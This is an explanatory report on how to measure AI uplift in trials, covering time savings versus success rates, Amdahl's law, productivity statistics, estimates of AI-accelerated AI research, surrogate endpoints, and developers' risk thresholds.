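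A trial with experts would probably rely more on time as a measure than a trial with novices. Most trained biologists can already carry out standard procedures, so AI can make them faster or more reliable but can't do much to raise their success rate. Because experts differ widely, each could do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. But a time saving on a routine procedure wouldn't show whether AI helps a team do something new. Righetti argues that researchers should start testing designs for such trials now, though expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

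### Repeating the trial

The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since developing a leading set of biology test questions can cost as much or more. He argues that giving some participants a different model adds little to the cost once a team has completed recruitment and set up the laboratory.

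Timing is more difficult because AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while Righetti was running the trial. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests, which companies can run on every model, still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

This works only if companies can act on a result that arrives after release. They can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Righetti also warns that safeguards can take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

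The first trial makes later ones easier to interpret because it gives researchers an estimate of what novices can do without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. For the core sequence, a fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 6.6% without it, a difference that a trial of the same size would almost certainly detect.

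## From faster steps to finished projects

Most results from these trials describe single steps, such as drafting a letter or keeping a dish of cells alive, but an employer or a security agency usually cares about the whole project. How we combine the results for single steps to estimate the effect on the project depends on whether the steps only take time or can also fail.

### When times add

Suppose a clerk takes 100 minutes to settle an insurance claim and spends 40 of them drafting letters. AI makes drafting four times as fast, so it takes 10 minutes. The other 60 minutes stay the same, and the claim takes 70 minutes in all. The clerk is therefore 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 times as fast overall. In general,

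overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the original time that went to the faster step, and s is how many times as fast that step has become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much extra processors will speed up a program.

| Speedup of the step | Overall, if the step took 40% of the time | Overall, if it took 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.67 times |
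| 4 times | 1.43 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.56 times | 3.57 times |
| Instant | 1.67 times | 5 times |

Making drafting ten times as fast instead of four saves only another six minutes per claim, because most of the remaining time goes to work that AI doesn't speed up. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, OpenAI says it similarly expects the AI research tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and limit further progress.

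The formula also reduces the savings from software trials. METR's returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, which would save 9% of the week for someone who spends half of it on such tasks.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the clerk drafts letters while waiting three days for an assessor's visit, faster drafting saves working time, but the customer doesn't get the money any sooner.

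### When probabilities multiply

Suppose an attack on a computer network needs five steps in a row, and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. A fairly small improvement at every step makes the whole attack about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

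If AI halves the time each step takes but doesn't change the chance of success, the attacker succeeds or fails sooner, but the chance of completing the attack is still 3.1%.

One very hard step can keep an attack unlikely to succeed, however much AI helps with the others. If AI makes four of the steps certain to succeed but the fifth still has a 1% chance, the whole attack has a 1% chance. AI seemed to help novices in RAND's cyber trial with the early steps, but that help may produce few finished attacks.

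Saved time can raise the chance of success if the attacker uses it to try again. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of failing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the chance of passing is 75%. The chance of completing all five steps is 0.75⁵, or 24%.

An attacker who can divide attempts freely between steps does better still, because some steps will succeed on the first attempt, leaving more for the others. Suppose an attempt takes a week without AI. The attacker finishes if at least five attempts succeed before the deadline.

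| Time per attempt | Chance of finishing in 5 weeks | Chance of finishing in 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.8 weeks | 10.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 weeks | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25 weeks | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Halving the time per attempt raises the chance of success from 3% to 62% when the attacker has a five-week deadline. It makes almost no difference when the deadline is 20 weeks, because the attacker would nearly always have finished anyway. A short trial can therefore overstate how much AI helps an attacker who has months.

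The attacker also has to notice each failure. If mistakes show up only at the end, the attacker has to repeat the whole attack, and two full attempts give only a 6.2% chance of success. A failed login is obvious at once, but a novice who orders the wrong laboratory materials may not find out for days. Sometimes a second attempt is impossible because a defender has noticed the first one or the materials have run out.

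### Repeated mistakes and uneven skill

These calculations assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is probably too optimistic for a novice who misunderstands the task and repeats the same mistake, and it may be too pessimistic for someone who can see what went wrong. The table shows how much the assumption matters when people get two attempts at each of five steps and succeed on the first attempt half the time.

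| Chance that the second attempt works after a failure | Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 24% |
| 80% | 90% | 59% |

The laboratory trials offer a little evidence about later attempts. In the Los Alamos pilot, six people failed on their first attempt and three of them completed every stage on their second, though experts helped anyone who got stuck. In Active Site's trial, nearly half of the people in the AI arm who requested cloning materials were still using a wrong combination in their last attempt. A chatbot can make repeated mistakes more likely by giving the same wrong advice each time, or less likely by helping people work out why they failed.

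Multiplying average success rates can also give the wrong answer because people differ in skill. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, as before, so multiplying the averages predicts that 3.1% of the group will complete all five steps. In fact about 30% would, almost all of them from the skilled half.

Extra attempts add less in a group like this. A second attempt at each step raises the share who finish from 30% to 48%, a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of almost eight in the group where everyone has a 50% chance at each step. To predict how extra time affects success, researchers therefore need to know how much people differ and how often they recover from a failure, as well as the average success rate at each step.

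### From minutes saved to national output

The formula for adding times also applies to a whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory estimated a 17% gain from Claude, assuming that people become five times as fast at 11% of work. With the same numbers, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) = 1.096, or a gain of just under 10%. Even if AI did that 11% instantly, the gain would be only 12%.

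The two results differ because the bottleneck formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, while Tamkin and McCrory's formula allows them to do more of the work that AI has made cheaper. For example, a company might commission market research that it previously couldn't afford. The larger estimate is reasonable if that extra work is useful, but too high if much of it isn't needed.

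Researchers have also asked workers how much time AI saves them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that American AI users in late 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%. These figures depend on workers' own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's study judged badly.

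In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

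The time saving may still have been real. The registers record pay and hours, not how much people produced, so employers could have gained from AI without paying more or cutting hours. The workers were also using much weaker chatbots than today's. But the study shows that people can report saving time for a year or more without any visible change in their pay or hours.

Saved minutes can fail to raise output. Suppose AI saves each of ten clerks in an insurance office 48 minutes in an eight-hour day. Together they save eight hours, or one clerk's working day. The insurer settles more claims only if more claims are waiting, and it cuts its wage bill only if it employs nine clerks instead of ten. If the number of claims and the clerks' paid hours stay the same, so does output per paid hour.

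Even when plenty of claims are waiting, 48 minutes scattered through the day may be too broken up to use for another claim. Letters may also pile up on the desk of the one supervisor who has to approve them. AI also creates new work. About 8% of the workers in the Danish study reported new tasks because of chatbots, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used them.

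AI's effect on productivity is still hard to see in national statistics. In November, Furman estimated in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from extra spending rather than from using AI, so the estimate for construction would be the same if the data centres stood idle. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity as well, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation.

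Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's rough estimate from July that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI would account for only a small part of the growth.

Furman divided firms into three groups. Most had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had hired people to find out how to use it. This added working hours before it added output, so their productivity fell. Perhaps 10% had worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If those firms account for a tenth of national output and have become 20% more productive, the national gain is only about 2%, less whatever the experimenting firms have lost. Furman expects the experimenting firms to gain eventually, and productivity growth to rise to about 2.5%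 a year.

US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity has so far been small and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They did most of the analysis by June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

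This is compatible with large time savings in individual trials. If AI made people twice as fast at a task that takes up 2% of the nation's working time, the bottleneck formula would give a national gain of only 1%.

### Faster AI research

AI companies use AI much more heavily than most firms, so savings on individual steps should show up sooner in their overall results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect in how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff.

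METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks (standard tests) in one year as in the previous two. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

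The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so there was no control group working without AI. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace of progress from 1 to about 1.7. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

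Doubling the pace of progress is not the same as making each researcher twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, in a July note for METR with which some colleagues disagree, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and combined code with other work using a standard economic formula:

research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

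With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8.

The bottleneck formula can't account for an eightfold rise in code. If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, instant coding would free up only half of researchers' time. They could then do twice as much other work, which would need twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers must therefore be using much more code per project, or producing code that is padded or barely useful. Kwa's rough central estimate for padding reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Combined with a model in which AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, that gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain per researcher, approximately.

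Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of it. Under one proposed rule that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take about a 3.5-fold gain.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to a much larger gain for researchers, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

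1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour, because 9^0.5 = 3. The range of two to three becomes four to nine.
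3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need ever more labour to maintain the faster pace. This takes Cotra's estimate to about ten.

Each step depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly, because it is self-reported. Kwa's figure of 3.5 times for a doubling is lower mainly because it refers to research alone. Cotra also allows for the computing power used in training and for ideas getting harder to find.

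In companies' reports, "ten times as fast" for researchers and "twice as fast" for progress may describe the same situation. Anthropic's safety threshold for dramatic acceleration is based on the overall pace of progress, so people's work could speed up several times over before the company reaches it.

### What OpenAI's success rates measure

In November, OpenAI published figures on individual research tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose sharply between March and October.

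| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If debugging rises from 26% of the delegated tasks to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even if the agents don't improve. There is no reason to think this explains the whole increase at OpenAI, but a rising success rate on delegated tasks can't by itself show how much better the agents have become.

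The GDPval formula for reviewing AI drafts shows how much time such a rise could save. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to delegate and check, the average time at a success rate of 23% is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a saving of 6%. At a success rate of 46%, the average is 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. Doubling the success rate multiplies the time saved by more than four, because at the lower rate delegating and checking take up most of the time that successful drafts save.

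OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. In October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. This measures only running time, so an agent that pursues a bad idea all night raises the figure as much as one that makes a discovery in the same number of hours.

The company came closer to measuring value when it asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of the team for three months' access. This implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6), assuming that a team's output is proportional to its size and that the remaining 60% would produce as much with agents as the full team without them. The question was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to work with a smaller team.

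Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company weights tasks by how long people would work on them, so the bottleneck formula gives a rough limit on the speedup. If the 26% took people no time and AI helped with nothing else, they would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

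### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The hours in OpenAI's table measure how difficult a task is, not how much time the agent saved. METR uses the same idea in its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A 50% time horizon of eight hours means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

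The system may need ten minutes or two days for such a task. The time it saves a person depends on how long they spend giving instructions and checking the result.

A longer time horizon therefore doesn't mean a proportionally larger time saving. A system whose horizon doubles from four hours to eight can take on harder tasks, but it may be no faster at the ones it could already do. A new version could also do the same tasks in half the time without any change in its horizon.

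Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Copying figures from 200 invoices might take a person four hours, and so might finding one subtle mistake in a proof. In its September report, OpenAI used estimates of how long a person would take, and an AI agent judged whether each task succeeded. The company also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

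OpenAI's November figures also allow a rough check on whether multiplying probabilities works for agents. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, a six-hour task would be like two three-hour tasks in a row. With three and six hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks predicts 0.46² = 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the prediction is 5% and the actual rate was 13%.

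Agents may do better than predicted because they notice and fix some of their mistakes. Researchers may also delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to manage them. Or some kinds of task may suit agents so well that extra length hardly matters, just as the skilled half of the invented group had little trouble with a fifth step. A system with a 50% time horizon of eight hours would complete a 40-hour project 3% of the time if each eight-hour stretch carried an independent 50% risk of failure. OpenAI's figures suggest that the true rate could be several times higher, but they stop at eight hours, so a company would have to test longer projects to find out.

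## Choosing an outcome measure

Researchers can rarely follow a project to its end, and nobody can run a real biological attack in a trial. They therefore have to measure a proxy, something earlier or safer, and judge how well it predicts the outcome they care about. Medical researchers face the same problem, because a trial that measures deaths can take many years. They have developed a test for whether a proxy is good enough.

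### How medicine tests a proxy

A drug trial may record blood pressure instead of strokes, or whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long patients live. Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint, and they call the result that matters to patients the target outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) note in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that 17% to 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate.

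Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a surrogate should capture the whole of a treatment's effect on the real outcome. Once we know a patient's proxy, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of what will happen to them:

chance of the outcome, given proxy and treatment = chance of the outcome, given proxy alone

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that a proxy must predict the real outcome, and that a treatment that changes the proxy must change the outcome too. The proxy should also account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For example, if two patients have had the same blood pressure, they should have the same risk of a stroke even if only one of them takes a blood pressure drug.

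Correlation with an outcome is weak evidence that a measure can stand in for it. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only people whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so anyone judging by heartbeats alone would have considered the treatment a success. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 10% of patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide died within a year, compared with 5% on placebo.

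An outcome measure from intensive care is more like a time saving. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug for severe sepsis that helped patients come out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

Even a proxy that passes Prentice's test can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the test doesn't account for causes that the proxy and the outcome share. For instance, experience makes a clerk both faster and more accurate, but making a clerk faster won't necessarily make them more accurate.

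### Applying the test to time

For time to pass the test, two letters that took equally long would have to be equally likely to contain an error, whether or not AI helped to write them. These invented figures show how time can fail:

| | Minutes per letter | Letters with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Quick clerk without AI | 20 | 5% |
| Slow clerk without AI | 40 | 10% |
| Quick clerk with AI | 10 | 15% |
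| Slow clerk with AI | 20 | 20% |

In both arms, the quicker clerk makes fewer mistakes. But AI halves the average time and raises the average error rate from 7.5% to 17.5%. A letter that took 20 minutes has a 5% chance of an error without AI and a 20% chance with it.

Trials show no consistent relationship between AI's effects on time and quality. With AI, professionals wrote faster and better, consultants comparing brands were faster but more often wrong, and physicians took longer but reasoned better. We could not tell from the time savings alone which arm did better work.

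A surrogate can also stop predicting the target outcome when a new model replaces an old one. Clerks may check every letter because their chatbot makes obvious mistakes, then stop checking when its successor makes fewer but subtler ones. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers to consider collecting data on the target outcome even when a trial is too small to test it, because the data can help validate the surrogate and reveal harm. In an AI trial, this could mean re-checking a sample of the finished work.

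Vaccaro and colleagues propose a numerical check for harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Before relying on such a task, researchers would show that it predicts, for example, more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25). That threshold is low, since it can leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also tests only whether the task predicts how well people perform, not whether it predicts how much AI helps them. People who are good at a harmless laboratory task may also be good at a dangerous one, but a model could contain much more information about the harmless task and so help more with it.

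### The alternatives to time

Success by a deadline is clearly defined and includes everyone in the trial. Researchers can often settle it with a physical test, such as whether the cells are alive. But a yes-or-no result contains little information, so trials need many people when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 430 people in each arm. At the Active Site trial's rate of about $12,400 per participant, that would cost nearly $11 million. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes only about 95 people in each arm.

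Milestones get more information from each person. Researchers can rank participants by how far they got, without having to decide how many points each step is worth:

| Furthest point reached | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 60% | 40% |
| Halfway | 30% | 50% |
| Finished | 10% | 10% |

When one person is picked at random from each arm, the person with AI got further in 39% of pairs, the person without it got further in 21%, and the two tied in 40%. Ranking participants by how far they got detects help that the success rate misses, but readers could wrongly assume that more people finished with AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend also recording the number and type of mistakes in each segment of a procedure. This requires someone to watch each participant, and ideally several observers who take notes independently.

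Quality scores suit work that can be better or worse rather than just right or wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that graders see the work in random order, without details that reveal which trial arm it came from. It also recommends a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, which means roughly that more than 70% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the pieces of work and not from the graders. Graders can still agree on a wrong answer if they all find it convincing. Grading is also slow. If two experts each spend half an hour on every report, 300 reports take 300 hours in total.

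A plain error rate treats a misspelt name and a wrongly refused claim as equal. Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the result:

| Per 100 letters | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, costing $5 each | 10 | 4 |
| Serious errors, costing $500 each | 1 | 2 |
| All errors | 11 | 6 |
| Total cost of errors | $550 | $1,020 |

AI cuts the number of errors almost in half but nearly doubles the harm they do. How much weight to give each type of error is a matter of judgement, so researchers should choose the weights before seeing the results. Rare errors are harder to measure, because even if auditors find no serious errors in 300 letters, the true rate could still be about 1%.

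Correct output per hour is close to what an employer pays for, provided that the hours include review and repair. This measure ignores the harm from wrong output, as the consulting trial showed, so it should be reported with an error rate. The result also depends on how the rates are averaged. If one clerk settles six claims correctly in an hour and another settles two in four hours, the average of their hourly rates is 3.25. But together they settled eight claims in five hours, or 1.6 an hour, the figure that determines the wage bill.

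Cost per success includes wages, AI fees and materials for every attempt, including the failures. In a misuse trial, researchers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. The measure is unstable when successes are rare. If a trial costs $600,000 and two people succeed, the cost per success is $300,000, but one more success would bring it down to $200,000. It also leaves out deterrents that a trial can't reproduce, such as the risk of arrest.

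Testing people without AI afterwards shows whether they learned anything or lost skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes loss of skill among the harms researchers should measure in both arms, and warns that some harms may appear only after long use or once the tool is gone. An employer whose staff will always have the tool may care less about this, unless staff need the skill to check the tool's work. What people can do without AI can also matter for security, because if a company bans a user for asking dangerous questions, the remaining risk depends partly on what that person can now do alone. The test requires an extra session, preferably weeks later, and some participants won't come back.

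### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Main measure | Report beside it | Use of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing or buying licences | Correct output per paid hour | Errors weighted by severity; performance without AI afterwards | Shows where the hours went |
| Releasing a model | Success by a deadline that is realistic for an attacker | Milestones; success of the AI working alone | Matters if the attacker has little time |
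| Choosing safeguards | Success with and without the safeguard | Milestones; cost per success | Shows how much a safeguard delays people |
| Forecasting | Success on the same task with successive models | Milestones; quality scores | Tracks time to a fixed standard |

For a release decision, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions instead of two: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers. The AI-alone condition is easy to add, and it matters more now that agents can complete whole attack chains.

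Milestones show which step a safeguard should protect. In Los Alamos, volunteers struggled when the AI gave wrong instructions for laboratory equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating such equipment. Those refusals would also slow down students and legitimate researchers, so a trial of the safeguard would need to measure by how much.

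Forecasting needs a measure that researchers can repeat cheaply. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift ratio from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large laboratory studies to find where AI helps, then building automatic tests of those points. Both ideas are sensible, but the data are scarce. Each trial supplies only one uplift ratio per model, so a formula with five benchmarks would need many more than five results to be reliable. The benchmark also becomes a new proxy, so it has to predict how much a model helps people, not just how capable the model is.

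### When time is the right measure

Time is a natural measure of uplift when the quality of the work is fixed and someone checks it, because people who finish sooner have then done the same work in less time. METR's pilot with two Claude models came close to this by comparing how long people took to reach the same measured performance. Time is also the natural measure for labour cost, as long as the employer rejects bad work and counts the minutes spent on it.

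Time can decide the outcome when an attacker or a defender has a short window. Say a company needs 24 hours to install a security update, and attackers need 40 hours to exploit the flaw it fixes. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 20 hours, they have four hours to break in. If AI also helps the company install the update in 15 hours, the attackers are too late again. But cutting the attackers' time from 400 hours to 200 would make no difference.

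Speed also matters when attackers are already capable. A criminal group that can break into five companies a month may be able to break into ten if each attack takes half as much work. The success rate per attempt would not change, even though the number of victims had doubled.

Whichever measure researchers choose, they should record time, because it helps explain the other results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active and idle time and reporting results both with and without adjusting for time. People with AI might score higher only because they enjoyed the task more and kept at it for longer. But if AI helps novices mainly by keeping them from giving up, adjusting for time would remove the effect that a security agency needs to know about.

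### What risk thresholds ask

AI developers publish thresholds at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds for weapons concern what people could do with the model, not how quickly they could do it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. In a trial, the measure closest to this threshold is whether participants succeed by a deadline. A model that only helps a novice write the same unworkable plan in half the time is no closer to meeting it.

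A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapons. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The usual trial, which compares novices with and without AI, can't test this. A better trial would give some teams the model and others a human specialist, and test whether the teams with the model do as well. Paskov and colleagues report that some uplift studies already give the control arm access to human experts.

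Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the speed of progress, not on how fast people work. One way to meet it is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, so a year at double speed is equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers for each of three risks: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. In cybersecurity, the second tier includes models that remove the bottlenecks stopping small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. Labour time is relevant to this tier because a shortage of skilled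 labour is one such bottleneck.

The thresholds also use different baselines from most trials. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its higher weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Trials today usually compare the model with today's internet. If novices succeeded 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 10% with today's internet and 20% with a new model, the trial would find that the model doubled the success rate, but the rate would be four times OpenAI's baseline. One expert told Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually rising baseline hides a large change in what people can do.

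None of these weapons thresholds specifies a success rate, so someone has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce that discretion by setting a statistical rule for material uplift, but their rule can miss important effects.

OpenAI acknowledges that its pre-release tests measure proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. The company has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out. After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, a level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under such a rule, the top of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate, because a trial that finds no significant uplift may still be compatible with a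 large uplift.

### Disagreements about evidence

Guidance published in 2026 consistently advises researchers to tie their measures to a decision before they start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a single main outcome, chosen in advance, or a combination with fixed weights. This prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and emphasising the one that improved. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured using several measures, including scores for parts of a task. The two recommendations are compatible if researchers use one measure to determine the result and the others to help explain it.

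Paskov and colleagues also pass on a suggestion that researchers ask decision-makers, before the trial, what they would conclude from different results. They stress that no single study can settle whether a system is safe. Researchers must choose one or a few routes to an attack, and finding no uplift on those is little evidence about the rest. A trial also measures how well people use AI now, while a release decision depends on how well they will use it after years of practice.

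The guidance differs on how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, rather than the usual 0.05, because false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, so they keep the usual threshold but want at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, and they advise against strict corrections for testing several outcomes. Romero-Severson and colleagues would not use formal hypothesis testing.

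A result with a p-value of 0.03 would count as suggestive under the strictest standard and as a warning under Vaccaro and colleagues' approach. The Los Alamos team would instead look at how the AI had changed people's behaviour.

The two statistical standards are nevertheless almost equally demanding when they apply to the same effect. For a rise in success from 5% to 10%, the numbers are:

| Standard | People needed in each arm |
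|---|---|
| p below 0.05, 80% chance of detection | 430 |
| p below 0.005, 80% chance of detection | 730 |
| p below 0.05, 95% chance of detection | 715 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of a much larger effect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% at their standard takes only about 75 people in each arm. But a trial of that size could easily miss a doubling, which might be serious if many people attempt an attack.

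Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a different rule of thumb for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI arm should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. Those two percentages are only loosely related. If AI enables one person in 100 to succeed, a group of 100 still has a 37% chance of containing no such person. The group would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

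Part of the disagreement comes from using one standard for different purposes. A strict threshold makes sense for a claim that other researchers will build on, but a company shouldn't wait for a p-value below 0.005 before adding a cheap safeguard.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for claims of safety. Researchers first state the largest gain they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the core tasks reached a 7-point gain, so the result would pass if the limit were 15 points but not if it were 5.

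### A reporting plan for one trial

Imagine an insurer with 300 clerks that wants to know whether to buy an AI assistant for settling claims. Before the trial, it publishes this plan:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Assignment | 60 teams of five clerks; a random half get the assistant for eight weeks |
| Comparison | The usual software and internet search, with other chatbots blocked |
| Main outcome | Correctly settled claims per paid hour, including review and repair |
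| Limit on harm | Serious errors may rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points |
| Checking | Auditors who don't know the arm re-check 20 random claims per clerk |
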